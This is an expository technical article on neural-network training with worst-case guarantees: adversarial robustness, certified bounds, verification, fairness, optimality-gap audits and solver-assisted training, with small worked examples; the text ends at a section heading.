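# Training neural networks with worst-case guarantees: how solvers enter the training loop, what they certify about robustness and fairness, and what they cost

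## Training loss, worst-case loss and certificates

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers. Training searches for values that make the function's outputs match known answers, and it normally measures success by the average error over a set of examples. That average can be very low even when a few inputs, or a small group of people, still get wrong answers. Training with worst-case guarantees also requires a proof, for instance that the error stays under a stated limit for every input in a stated set. People want such proofs mostly for uses where a single failure can do serious harm. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) mentions manoeuvre advice for unmanned aircraft. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) mentions credit scoring and crime risk assessment, where a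 network might treat similar people differently.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Networks consist of layers of units. A unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and adds a constant, the bias. In a ReLU network (the name stands for rectified linear unit) it then passes a positive result unchanged and turns a negative one into zero:

$$h_i^{l}=\max\bigl(0,\;w_i^{l}\cdot h^{l-1}+b_i^{l}\bigr)$$

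Here $h_i^l$ is the output of unit $i$ in layer $l$, $w_i^l$ holds its weights and $b_i^l$ is its bias. ReLU is the most common activation function today, according to *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2023), a survey of how linear optimisation applies to neural networks. The final layer usually has no ReLU. The list $\theta$ contains all the weights and biases, and $f_\theta(x)$ is the network's output for the input $x$.

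Ma and colleagues use a network with two inputs and two hidden units as an example:

$$h_1=\max(0,\,x_1+6x_2),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,x_1-6x_2),\qquad f(x)=1-0.1\,h_1-0.1\,h_2$$

An output of zero or more means "yes", and a negative output means "no". At the input $(4,0)$, both hidden units equal 4 and the output is 0.2, so the decision is "yes".

The average training loss over $n$ examples $(x_i,y_i)$, each an input with its correct answer, is

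$$J(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\bigl(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\bigr)$$

where $\ell$ scores how wrong one output is. The obvious score is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. But a tiny change in the weights almost never changes the number of mistakes, so this score gives no hint about which way to move. Trainers replace it with a surrogate, a smooth quantity that stands in for the one that matters. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (2026) lists the logistic, hinge and exponential losses as the usual choices, and describes the same substitution for measures of unfairness. When the correct answer is yes, the logistic loss is $\ell=\log(1+e^{-f(x)})$. It shrinks as the output grows and equals $\log 2$, about 0.69, exactly where the decision flips. At $(4,0)$ it is 0.60.

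A gradient step nudges all the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest on a small random batch $B$ of examples:

$$\theta\;\leftarrow\;\theta-\frac{\alpha}{|B|}\sum_{(x,y)\in B}\nabla_\theta\,\ell\bigl(f_\theta(x),y\bigr)$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the step size. With the single example $(4,0)$ and $\alpha=0.01$, the output bias rises from 1 to about 1.0045 and the weight on $h_1$ rises from −0.1 to about −0.082, so the output increases, as it should. Stochastic gradient descent repeats this step many thousands of times. It works very well, but Huchette and colleagues note that it is not generally guaranteed to reach the lowest possible loss.

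### Three meanings of "worst case"

People use the phrase "worst-case guarantee" for at least three different claims, and a proof of one is usually no help with the others.

One kind of guarantee is a proof that the trained weights $\theta$ have a training loss $J(\theta)$ close to $J^\star$, the lowest that any weights of the same network could reach. The difference $J(\theta)-J^\star$ is called the optimality gap. Yeganegi, Eamaz and Soltanalian (2026) stress in *Training Under Challenge* that a flat training curve does not prove the gap is small, because training may have got stuck at a loss above the optimum. Finding better weights proves that the gap has at least a certain size. If training stops at a loss of 0.30 and somebody constructs other weights for the same network with a loss of 0.22, the gap is at least 0.08. An upper limit on the gap is much harder to prove, because the argument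 must cover all possible weights and not only those that somebody has tried.

Another claim keeps the weights fixed and lets the input vary. For an example $(x,y)$ and a set $C(x)$ of allowed inputs around it, the worst-case loss is

$$\max_{x'\in C(x)}\ell\bigl(f_\theta(x'),y\bigr)$$

For images, the usual set is $C_\epsilon(x)=\{x':\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon\}$, which contains every image that differs from the original by at most $\epsilon$ in each pixel. The notes to a 2018 tutorial by Mądry and Kolter, *Adversarial Robustness*, show how far the worst-case loss can exceed the average loss. In the chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, they train a small network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. It misclassifies 0.2% of the training images and 1.1% of the test images. The test error rises to 71% when a gradient search can change each pixel by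 up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The remaining claim is about groups. Here the quantity of interest is the average loss within the group that fares worst, and training looks for

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{g}\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\bigl[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\bigr]$$

where $P_g$ is the distribution of examples in group $g$. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a test case by pasting photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto backgrounds of water or land. Of 4,795 training pictures only 56 showed a waterbird on land. An ordinarily trained network classified every training picture correctly and 97.3% of the test pictures, but in the worst of the four groups its test accuracy was 60.0%. Work on this objective has continued, partly by questioning it: Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, object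 that comparing raw losses assumes a unit of loss means the same for every group.

A group's loss is an average over its members, so a low value does not guarantee a low loss for any particular member. It also does not guarantee equality between groups. The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) reports that improving worst-group performance does not guarantee better scores on measures that compare groups, though some studies have found that the two improve together.

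A network can also satisfy a worst-case guarantee and still be useless. Zhang and Sun (2025) point out in *Correct-By-Construction* that a network with all its weights at zero gives the same answer for every input, so it passes any test of fairness between individuals.

### The min-max training problem

To train for the worst input instead of merely measuring it, one puts the worst-case loss where the ordinary loss used to stand:

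$$\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{x'\in C(x_i)}\ell\bigl(f_\theta(x'),y_i\bigr)$$

This formula still averages the loss over training examples. The inner maximum covers every allowed change to one example, but minimizing the average can raise the loss on some examples to lower it on others, so even a perfect solution can leave some training examples vulnerable. Each input must be checked separately to determine whether it is safe.

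The order of the two operations also matters, because with the maximum inside the minimum, the harmful input can depend on the weights. Mądry and Kolter describe this as letting the attacker move second, with full knowledge of the network. If the changes were fixed in advance, the network could learn to handle them and still fail on a new one.

To take a gradient step on this objective, the trainer first searches $C(x_i)$ for the worst input, then computes the usual gradient as if that input had been the training example. This follows from Danskin's theorem, by which the gradient of a maximum is the ordinary gradient taken at the point where the maximum occurs. Strictly, the theorem applies only when the search finds the true maximum, but according to the tutorial, training improves in practice as the search improves. On the tutorial's MNIST network, training with an approximate search reduced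 the error under attack from 71% to 2.8%, though the 2.8% counts only the failures that this kind of attack can find.

### Lower bound, exact value, upper bound

There are three ways to handle the inner maximum. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, writes the relation between them as a pair of inequalities, which in the notation used here become

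$$\ell\bigl(f_\theta(x_{\text{adv}}),y\bigr)\;\le\;\max_{x'\in C(x)}\ell\bigl(f_\theta(x'),y\bigr)\;\le\;\overline{\ell}(x,y)$$

The attack on the left searches for a harmful input, usually by projected gradient descent (PGD), which climbs the loss in small steps and returns to the allowed set whenever it steps outside. Any input $x_{\text{adv}}$ it finds belongs to that set, so the worst case is at least that bad and may be worse. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) point out in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* that PGD's failure to find a damaging change does not mean none exists, and that pushing down a lower bound need not push down the quantity it bounds. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation* (2018) gives an example. PGD ran for 200 iterations with 10 random restarts against a small network, which still classified the image as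 an 8, but a solver found an allowed change that made the network classify it as a 2.

A solver is a program that searches a whole space of possibilities and returns an optimum with a proof that nothing better exists. If it has to stop early, it can still report a proven bound. A solver can compute the middle term of the inequality exactly, but this is NP-hard, so in practice the time needed can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

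The right-hand side is quick to compute and never smaller than the true maximum. The simplest way to get such an upper bound is to propagate lower and upper limits through the network layer by layer.

The two-unit network illustrates all three. Suppose the correct answer at $(4,0)$ is yes, and the allowed inputs are $0\le x_1\le 8$ and $-1\le x_2\le 1$. A search that stops at $(6,0)$ has found an output of −0.2, a loss of 0.80. An exact method can consider the cases in which each hidden unit is on or off. With both on, $h_1+h_2=2x_1$, which is at most 16. With only one on, $x_1$ cannot exceed 6 and the sum is at most 12. With both off, the sum is zero. The lowest possible output is therefore $1-1.6=-0.6$, and the worst-case loss is 1.04. Interval limits allow each hidden unit to reach 14 separately, which gives an output of −1.8 and a loss of 1.95. This loss is higher than the true worst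 case only because the interval limits ignore the fact that no input produces 14 in both units at once.

Narrower sets around the same point give different verdicts:

| Allowed inputs | Lowest output, exact | Lowest output, interval limits | What interval limits settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0\le x_1\le8$, $\lvert x_2\rvert\le1$ | −0.6 | −1.8 | nothing; the decision does flip, e.g. at $(8,1)$ |
| $3.5\le x_1\le4.5$, $\lvert x_2\rvert\le0.2$ | 0.1 | −0.14 | nothing, although the decision never flips |
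| $3.5\le x_1\le4.5$, $\lvert x_2\rvert\le0.05$ | 0.1 | 0.04 | the decision is provably always yes |

A verifier is a program that tries to prove such statements about a trained network. Interval limits are an incomplete verifier, because anything they prove is true but they can fail to decide, as in the table's middle row. A complete verifier decides every case if it has enough time. It typically uses branch and bound, which splits the problem into subproblems and discards those whose bounds show they cannot affect the answer. A successful proof is called a certificate. For a network with many classes, the proof is about a margin. If the correct class's score provably stays above every other score throughout $C(x)$, no allowed change can alter the decision.

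A complete verifier is guaranteed to reach an answer only if it has unlimited time, and real runs have time limits. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the annual competition for verifiers. A tool earns 10 points for proving a property or for giving a valid counterexample, which is a concrete input that violates the property. It earns nothing for a timeout or an "unknown", and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to prove it, because anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it.

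### From certificates to accuracy and fairness

Two percentages summarise a classifier trained this way. Natural accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that it classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier has proved that the classification is correct and stays correct under every allowed change. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on the true share of inputs that stay correctly classified under every allowed change, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound.

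Certified accuracy also depends on the verification method. Zhang and colleagues tested two methods on an MNIST network trained with interval bounds for pixel changes of up to 0.3. Interval bounds certified 89.3% of the test images, while CROWN, whose bounds are typically much tighter, certified 34.7%. Kaulen and colleagues report that current practice is to use a complete verifier for the final figure. This removes much of the dependence on method, but an input that the verifier cannot settle in time still counts as uncertified.

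A network is robust if every allowed change to an input leaves its answer correct. It is individually fair if two people get the same decision whenever they match, or nearly match, in everything except protected attributes such as race or gender. Ma and colleagues use the small network above as a fairness example. They treat $x_1$ as the protected attribute, so the widest set in the table describes the people who count as similar to the one at $(4,0)$, and the "no" at $(8,1)$ is discrimination. Fairness over the whole input space is harder to prove than robustness around one data point because the verifier must consider all possible pairs of similar people. Zhang and Sun describe an earlier study of 25 classifiers in which verification found violations in 19, left 6 undecided and proved none fair.

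Gradient training does not prove that the weights are the best possible or that the network behaves well on every input. If the network is tiny, a solver may be able to choose the weights. For a somewhat larger network, a solver can still find the exact worst-case input for given weights, and the next training step can use that input. When even this takes too long, a provable upper bound replaces the exact worst-case loss in training. The same techniques, with changes, apply to fairness between individuals and between groups. The available computing time limits how much of the work can be exact, and a verifier has to check the finished network before anyone relies on it.

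## What gradient training leaves unproved

The smallest ReLU network has a single weight, $f(x)=\max(0,wx)$. Suppose there is one training example, the input $x=1$ with the correct answer $y=1$, and the loss is the squared error:

$$J(w)=\bigl(\max(0,w)-1\bigr)^2,\qquad J'(w)=\begin{cases}2(w-1) & \text{if } w>0\\ 0 & \text{if } w<0\end{cases}$$

The weight $w=1$ gives a loss of 0. Training from $w=0.5$ reaches it because the derivative is −1 and each step raises $w$. If training starts at $w=-1$, the unit is off, so its output is 0 and the loss is 1. A slightly larger or smaller weight leaves the unit off, so the gradient is exactly zero and $w$ never changes. The optimality gap is 1, the entire loss, and neither a longer run nor a different step size reduces it.

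The gradient is zero at $w=1$ as well, so a stopping rule that uses only the gradient cannot distinguish the best weight from a useless one. In *A Solver + Gradient Descent Training Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks*, Ashok, Nagisetty and colleagues (2022) gave this as a reason to have a solver search the weights around the point where gradient descent stops.

Convergence proofs for gradient methods have the same limitation. *Unified convergence analysis for gradient descent optimization methods* (Ibragimov and Jentzen, 2026) covers eleven methods, including Adam, probably the most popular. It proves that every run whose weights stay bounded converges to a critical point, where the gradient is zero. The proof needs suitably shrinking step sizes and a smooth activation function such as GELU, so it excludes ReLU. Even where the proof applies, it does not bound how far the loss at the critical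 point is above the minimum.

### Dead units in large networks

*Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning* (Do, Hannibal and Jentzen, 2024) proves that the problem persists in large ReLU networks with random starting weights, even though some of their thousands of units can be expected to start switched on.

Each unit in the first hidden layer has some chance of starting out negative for every possible input, so a very wide layer almost certainly contains several such dead units. A dead unit receives no gradient, so stochastic gradient descent, momentum methods and Adam never change its weights, whatever their step sizes.

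Dead units matter because live ones could have lowered the loss. This is easiest to see in a network with one hidden layer. Three ReLU units can form a narrow bump,

$$\max(0,t-a)-2\max(0,t-b)+\max(0,t-c),$$

where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are equally spaced and $t$ is a weighted sum of the inputs. If the bump sits over a single training example, it can shrink the error there without changing any other prediction. A network with three dead units and some remaining error is thus always worse than the best network of the same size. Do and colleagues prove a version of this for deep networks. They conclude that the probability of missing the minimum tends to one, at least exponentially fast, as the first layer gets wider or the network gets deeper.

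The theorem assumes that even the best weights leave some error. This is realistic when the network has too few weights for its data, since such ReLU networks have no zero-loss weights for generic training inputs, according to *On non-approximability of zero loss global L^2 minimizers by gradient descent* (2023). The theorem does not apply if the network is large enough to fit every example exactly. It also does not establish how far the loss reached by training is from the minimum. Do and colleagues stress that training may still end close to the optimum. Their result only rules out reaching the exact minimum as the explanation for training's success.

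### Hard data sets and separated minima

*The Computational Complexity of Training ReLU(s)* (2018) shows that finding the best weights for even a single ReLU unit is NP-hard, so a better algorithm would not remove the difficulty in general. The proof starts from the set cover problem, which asks whether $k$ of the given subsets together contain every element of a larger set. It turns each subset into a weight and each element into a training example with target output 0. The unit can fit that example only if the weights of the subsets containing the element cancel a positive term. An algorithm that always trained one unit optimally in polynomial time would therefore also solve set cover in polynomial time.

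This construction needs many input dimensions. Froese and Hertrich (2023), in *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension*, show that two are enough if the network has two layers and the number of hidden units may grow. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm trains all such networks optimally. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Provable and Scalable Training of Quantized Neural Networks with Ising Optimization*, turn the training of networks whose weights take finitely many values into an exactly equivalent convex problem, but note that the hardness remains in the convex constraint. All these results concern worst-case data sets. They rule out a fast method that is guaranteed to train optimally on every data set, but they do not show that training on photographs or loan records is hard.

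Extra weights do not guarantee an easy search. Li and colleagues construct an overparameterised ReLU network, one with more weights than it needs to fit its data, whose zero-loss weights form two disconnected sets. The effect already appears in

$$f(x)=a_1\max(0,w_1x)+a_2\max(0,w_2x)$$

with the examples $(1,1)$ and $(-1,1)$. A unit with a positive $w$ responds only to the input 1, and a unit with a negative $w$ only to −1. A perfect fit needs one of each, so either $w_1>0>w_2$ or $w_2>0>w_1$. To pass continuously from one arrangement to the other, $w_1$ has to cross zero. At that moment the first unit outputs nothing and the second can fit only one of the two examples, so the average squared loss is at least 0.5.

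The separation is harmless in itself because either set gives a perfect result, but some starting points lead to neither. If all four weights start small and positive, both units are active only for the input 1. Gradient descent with small steps then fits that example, but the output for the input −1 stays at 0. The average loss settles at 0.5, even though the network has twice as many weights as examples.

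A third unit removes the barrier. It can take over the second unit's role while the loss stays at zero, which frees the second unit to replace the first, and so on until the two have swapped. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) proves more generally that adding even one unit beyond the minimum number connects the copies of a global minimum into a single set. But that set need not contain every zero-loss solution. *Explaining Landscape Connectivity of Low-cost Solutions for Multilayer Nets* (2019) shows that for a two-layer network of any width, there is some data set for which the global minima are not all connected.

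### When training provably reaches the optimum

Some positive results also help explain why gradient training works so well in practice. In *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks Have a Favorable Loss Landscape*, Karhadkar, Murray and colleagues (2023) divide the space of weights into regions according to which units are on for which examples. For squared loss and a generic data set, they prove that most regions, both by count and by volume, contain no bad local minimum. But a training run can still end in one of the other regions.

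A stronger kind of theorem describes the training process itself in a very wide network. Because so many units contribute to the output, small changes to each unit's weights can together change it a great deal. If the weights barely move, most units keep the same on-off pattern on the training examples, and the output responds almost linearly to the weights. If these small changes can also correct any combination of errors on those examples, each training step can remove at least a fixed fraction of the loss.

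Yeganegi and colleagues work out one set of conditions for a two-layer ReLU network with $n$ training inputs of length 1 and randomly chosen starting weights. They use a table with a row and a column for each example. The entry for examples $i$ and $k$ is $x_i\cdot x_k$ times the probability that a random unit is on for both. The smallest eigenvalue of this table, $\lambda_0$, must be above zero, which fails for instance if two inputs are identical. The weights must stay close to their starting values, and the number of hidden units $p$ must be large enough. If the gradient step changes all the eligible units at once, it is sufficient that

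$$p\;\ge\;\max\left\{\frac{16R}{\lambda_0}\log\frac n\delta,\;\frac{32\,E^2n^2R}{\pi\lambda_0^2}\right\}$$

where $E$ is a limit on the length of the error vector, $R$ measures how strongly the inputs overlap, and $\delta$ is the permitted probability of failure. A gradient step then removes at least the fraction $\lambda_0/(8R)$ of the loss.

With 1,000 examples, errors of about 1 on each, $R=10$ and $\lambda_0=0.1$, the second term is roughly $10^{13}$ hidden units. Yeganegi and colleagues call the requirement conservative and do not present it as a prediction of the width needed in practice, but nobody can use it to certify an ordinary network. The result is consistent with the theorem about dead units, which assumes that some error is unavoidable, because these very wide networks can fit all their data with units left over.

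Other theorems apply to modified training procedures. Yeganegi and colleagues discuss a 2025 proof by Akiyama that updating one block of variables at a time reaches the global optimum in squared-error regression. The proof requires hidden layers of equal width, a data matrix in which no row is a linear combination of the others, and an activation function whose slope stays above a fixed positive number. ReLU fails the last condition because its slope is zero for negative inputs.

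When a training run meets the assumptions of such a theorem, the theorem establishes the optimality gap without further testing. But each theorem covers one combination of architecture, loss, data and training procedure, and a checkpoint (a saved set of weights) usually comes from a run that none of them covers. Someone who has only the checkpoint may be unable to check the assumptions, because the wide-network conditions depend on how far the weights have moved from their starting values.

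### Auditing a checkpoint with rival networks

For checkpoints that no theorem covers, Yeganegi and colleagues propose an audit called Training Under Challenge. The auditor fixes the architecture, data, loss and numerical precision, then tries to build a better network within those limits. The auditor can keep the hidden layers and solve for the best final layer, retrain one block while the rest stays fixed, or rebuild several stretches separately and join them. A stretch that looks better on its own can make later layers perform worse, so the auditor always assembles the complete new network and recomputes the original loss. If the new network's loss is lower, the checkpoint's optimality gap is at least the difference, which anyone can check by running both networks.

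The checkpoint's status depends on how it compares with a reference network chosen in advance and with the best network found so far. The table shows the rules for a reference loss of 0.40, a best known loss of 0.22 and a tolerance of 0.01.

| Status | Current loss | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Red | above 0.41 | the reference network is better |
| Yellow | above 0.23, up to 0.41 | the checkpoint matches the reference, but a better rival exists |
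| Green | 0.23 or lower | the required searches found nothing materially better |
| Inconclusive | any | a required search did not finish |

The audit found large gaps in image-denoising networks with coarsely rounded weights and activations. At full precision and at 8 bits, the rivals improved the loss by less than 0.003%. With 4-bit weights and activations the median improvement was 38.5%, and with 2-bit weights and 4-bit activations it was 10.8%. These medians come from only three runs per setting.

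Yeganegi and colleagues then restarted training from identical checkpoints to find the causes. More ordinary training turned all five 4-bit checkpoints green, so their original training had stopped too early. It turned only one of five checkpoints with 2-bit weights green, but solving the final layer exactly during training turned all five green. Networks with 1-bit weights stayed red no matter how they were trained. In the main study, training took 0.54 hours on an A100 processor, and the audit and repairs took longer, at 0.60 hours.

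Green is much weaker evidence than red or yellow. For example, suppose the single unit from the start of this section has an adjustable output weight, so that $f(x)=a\max(0,wx)$, and the audit consists of solving for the best $a$. At $w=-1$ the hidden unit outputs 0, so changing $a$ has no effect on the network's output. If the reference is a network that always outputs 0, the checkpoint gets a green status even though its optimality gap is 1.

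Yeganegi and colleagues prove that training can keep making progress forever and still fall short of the best possible fit. Their construction has two hidden units and at least four training examples. One unit outputs 0 on every example. The other is active on every example except the last, so the network's output for the last example is always 0. Gradient training improves the fit on the other examples but never changes the output for the last one. Each time the auditor solves for the best output weights given the current hidden units, training goes on to reach the new target.

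In one instance with four examples, all with the answer 1, the loss (half the average squared error) starts at 0.625. The status is red because a network that always outputs 0 has a loss of 0.5. It turns yellow below 0.5 and green at 0.339. The auditor then finds a rival with a loss of 0.261 and, after training reaches it, another with 0.225. The ninth rival has a loss of 0.160 and the ninety-ninth 0.129. Each rival is the exact optimum for the hidden units at that moment, and training reaches them all. Yet the losses converge to 0.125, although the same network could reach 0 if its second unit were revived.

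### What an upper limit on the gap requires

To turn a green status into an upper limit on the gap, the auditor must show that the searches could have reduced every relevant kind of error. For squared loss, Yeganegi and colleagues compute this from the error vector $e$, which lists the errors on all outputs of all examples. Each search $r$ comes with a matrix $Q_r$ that gives a proven minimum for its improvement, $e^\top Q_r e/(2n)$. Let $Q$ be a weighted average of these matrices and $I$ the largest improvement that any search achieved. The largest is at least as big as the average, so, ignoring numerical error,

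$$I\;\ge\;\frac{e^\top Qe}{2n}=\kappa J(\theta),\qquad \kappa=\frac{e^\top Qe}{\|e\|^2},\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad J(\theta)-J^\star\le\frac{I}{\kappa}$$

They tested the formula on a ResNet-18, a standard image network, which they trained to imitate the outputs of another network of the same class, so the lowest possible loss was known to be 0. The test used 24 images with ten outputs each, or 240 output directions. At each of five checkpoints, eight searches together covered all 240. After 20 passes through the training data, for example, the true gap was 6.475. The best search improved the loss by 1.784 and $\kappa$ was 0.158, which gives a limit of about 11.3. Over the five checkpoints, the limit was 1.74 to 3.02 times the true gap. A more cautious version, which allows for the worst possible error vector instead of the actual one, gave limits 480 to 6,449 times too large.

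These ratios confirm the calculation on a real network, but the limit has little practical use. The inequality $\kappa J(\theta)\le I$ means that $I/\kappa$ is at least as large as the loss. Since a squared loss is never negative, the gap is already at most $J(\theta)$, and in this test it was exactly $J(\theta)$.

A useful limit has to separate the error that training could remove from the error that it could not. Yeganegi and colleagues prove a limit that does this, under an extra condition on the error that remains at the optimum. They tested it on a network for handwritten digits in which only the final layer could change. The lowest possible loss was 0.026, and with well-chosen searches the limit was typically 4.8 times the true gap. But with squared loss, the best final layer can be found exactly by least squares, so here too the optimum could be found without the audit. For an ordinary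 deep network, proving that training came close to the optimum still requires a covering argument of this kind or a solver that can rule out all better weights.

### The same problem over inputs

Gradient searches for the worst input, such as PGD, fail in much the same way. Consider a network with one input and two hidden units,

$$g(x)=\max(0,-x)+3\max(0,x-0.5),\qquad -1\le x\le 1,$$

and the requirement that $g(x)$ never exceeds 1.2. The function falls from 1 to 0 between $x=-1$ and $x=0$, stays at 0 until $x=0.5$, and then climbs to 1.5 at $x=1$. The requirement is therefore false. Whether gradient ascent with small steps discovers this depends on where it starts:

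| Start | Slope there | End point | Value of $g$ at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 1 | 1.5 |

The search from −0.1 ends at a local maximum on the edge of the allowed set. The search from 0.2 does not move, for the same reason that the dead unit did not learn. Someone who tried only these two starting points would report a highest value of 1 and might conclude that the network meets the requirement, but they would have proved only that the maximum is at least 1.

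Random restarts are the usual remedy. Only starts between 0.5 and 1, a quarter of the interval, lead to the true maximum, so the probability that $k$ independent starts all miss it is $(3/4)^k$. That is about 6% after 10 starts and under 1% after 17. More starts never lower the best value found, and a single input with $g(x)>1.2$ disproves the claim that $g(x)\le 1.2$ everywhere.

The calculation works only because the shape of $g$ is known. If the second term were $150\max(0,x-0.99)$, the maximum would still be 1.5 at $x=1$, but only one random start in 200 would lead to it. Ten starts would miss it 95% of the time, and bringing that risk below 1% would take 919. Adding inputs also makes the maximum harder to find. If a network adds up ten copies of the original $g$, each with its own input, a random start reaches the true maximum only if all ten inputs fall in the right quarter, a chance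 of one in 1,048,576. An auditor who does not know the shape of the function cannot work out these odds, so no number of failed restarts gives an upper bound on the maximum.

A limit on the network's slope can give an upper bound on its maximum. The slope of $g$ is never steeper than 3, so if $g$ is evaluated at points 0.1 apart, including both ends, its maximum can exceed the highest value found by at most $3\times0.05=0.15$. This proves that $g$ never exceeds 1.65. But with ten inputs, a grid with 21 points per input has $21^{10}$ points, about 17 trillion, and an image has hundreds or thousands of inputs. A solver can instead find the exact maximum of $g$ by considering which units are on.

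A failed search also misdirects training. Suppose training adjusts the two slopes in $g(x)=a\max(0,-x)+b\max(0,x-0.5)$ to lower its maximum, starting from $a=1$ and $b=3$. If the attack always begins at −0.1, it returns $x=-1$, where the output depends only on $a$, so each training step lowers $a$ and leaves $b$ unchanged. Eventually the attack finds a value close to 0 while the true maximum is still 1.5. A fresh random start at every step would help, since about a quarter of the steps would then lower $b$. With the narrow peak, only about one step in 200 would lower it.

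## Using a solver to choose the weights

When a solver chooses the weights, the training data are fixed and the weights are the unknowns, whereas in verification the weights are fixed and the solver searches over inputs. A verifier can treat one input at a time, so its problem grows with the network. The training problem also grows with the data set, because the same weights must suit every example and the solver needs a separate copy of the network's units for each one.

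Training also creates products of unknowns. A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) has linear constraints and some variables that must be whole numbers. Its constraints can include an unknown multiplied by a known number, but not by another unknown. In $a\max(0,wx)$, the input $x$ is known, but the weights $a$ and $w$ are both unknown, and $a$ multiplies a quantity that depends on $w$. Each method below has to handle this product.

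### GDSolver: solving for the last layer

GDSolver, which Ashok and colleagues published in 2022, leaves every layer except the last to gradient descent. It works as follows:

1. Train the whole network by gradient descent while the validation loss, measured on examples held back from training, keeps falling.
2. When it stops falling, run each training example $x_t$ through all the layers but the last and record the result $h_t$.
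3. Write the last layer as a MILP whose unknown weights may differ from their present values by at most a radius $r$.
4. Solve the MILP and copy the solution back into the network.
5. Return to step 1, unless the validation loss has reached its target or the allowed number of rounds is used up.

Since $h_t$ is now a known number, the product has disappeared. For regression, where the network predicts a quantity, the solver looks for last-layer weights $w$ and a bias $b$ such that

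$$|w\cdot h_t+b-y_t|\;<\;|\hat w\cdot h_t+\hat b-y_t|\quad\text{for every example }t,$$

where $\hat w$ and $\hat b$ are the present values. Each example's error is thus capped at its present size. The solver does not minimise anything here and accepts any weights that meet all the caps. Earlier MILP formulations required the network to reproduce every label exactly, and Ashok and colleagues consider the looser requirement essential for avoiding overfitting, which means fitting the training examples at the expense of new ones.

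For classification, the solver maximises $\sum_t c_t$, the number of correctly classified examples, where the variable $c_t$ can equal 1 only if the correct class has the highest output for example $t$.

Whether the solver can free the unit stuck at $w=-1$, where the loss is 1, depends on the radius. With $r=1$, the solver searches from −2 to 0, where the output is always 0, and finds nothing better. With $r=1.5$, the range extends to 0.5, and the best weight is $w=0.5$, with a loss of 0.25. Gradient descent can continue from there to $w=1$. If the solver only had to satisfy the cap, it could also return $w=0.01$, which is enough to switch the unit on. A larger radius makes the search slower and allows weights that overfit the training data, so Ashok and colleagues limit it. A failed search therefore rules out better weights only within that radius.

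The example is favourable because the dead unit is in the last layer. Solving for the last layer cannot revive a dead unit in a hidden layer, as the audit example showed.

A failed search in regression does not rule out weights with a much lower average loss, because the solver rejects any weights that even slightly increase one example's error. If the output has no ReLU, the squared loss is a convex function of the last layer's weights. Once its gradient with respect to those weights is zero, the last layer is already the best one for the given hidden layers, so no other last-layer weights can shrink every error. In this setting, the solver can speed up unfinished training but cannot improve a run that has converged.

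The regression results are consistent with that interpretation. Ashok and colleagues trained networks on four simple target functions and compared 20 epochs (passes through the data) of their best gradient method with 10 epochs followed by one solver call. The table gives the mean squared error on test data.

| Target function | 10 epochs | 20 epochs | 10 epochs and solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 0.579 | 0.241 | 0.109 |
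| Affine | 16.5 | 8.08 | 7.21 |
| Polynomial of degree 4 | 93.9 | 20.8 | 12.1 |
| Trigonometric and exponential formula | 10.4 | 4.21 | 3.32 |

The solver version reportedly had 31.5% lower error on average, and it took 48% less time than 20 epochs of gradient descent. But gradient descent had not stalled at epoch 10, since it cut the error by at least half between epochs 10 and 20 on every function. The comparison also leaves out least squares, which can find the best last layer without a MILP.

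GDSolver alternated twice between gradient descent and the solver on the image sets MNIST and CIFAR-10. It reached 96% accuracy on MNIST with half the training data that the best gradient method needed, and was also ahead on CIFAR-10 when data were scarce. Each solver call used only 32 images, all of which the network misclassified at that point. The solver can prove the most images out of those 32 that any last layer within the radius can classify correctly. Each call leaves out the images that the network already classifies correctly, so the new weights could misclassify some of them.

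### Updating one hidden layer at a time

Choosing the weights of a single hidden layer can be written as a MILP if all the other layers stay fixed. The layer's inputs are then known, the later layers multiply its outputs by known weights, and integer variables represent which ReLUs are on. Ashok and colleagues restrict the solver to the last layer, saying the problem would otherwise be non-linear, but that is true only when several layers are unknown at once.

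Solving for the hidden weights can reduce the loss when solving for the last layer cannot. Gradient descent left the two-unit network $a_1\max(0,w_1x)+a_2\max(0,w_2x)$ with a loss of 0.5 because both units were off at $x=-1$, where changing $a_1$ and $a_2$ has no effect. Solving for the hidden weights gives $w_1=1/a_1$ and $w_2=-1/a_2$, which reduces the loss to 0.

Exactly optimizing some weights while holding the others fixed never increases the training loss, but repeating these updates does not guarantee the best network. Suppose $f(x)=a\max(0,wx)$ has $a=w=-1$ and must output 1 at $x=1$. Changing only $a$ leaves the output at 0 because the hidden unit outputs 0, and changing only $w$ cannot raise the output above 0 because $a$ is negative. Neither update can lower the loss from 1, although setting both weights to 1 would lower it to 0.

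These updates also soon become too large for a solver. Each example needs an on-off variable for every ReLU in the updated layer and all later ones. With 10,000 examples, a single layer of 1,000 ReLUs needs ten million of these variables, or fewer if some ReLUs are known to be always on or always off.

### Networks with whole-number weights

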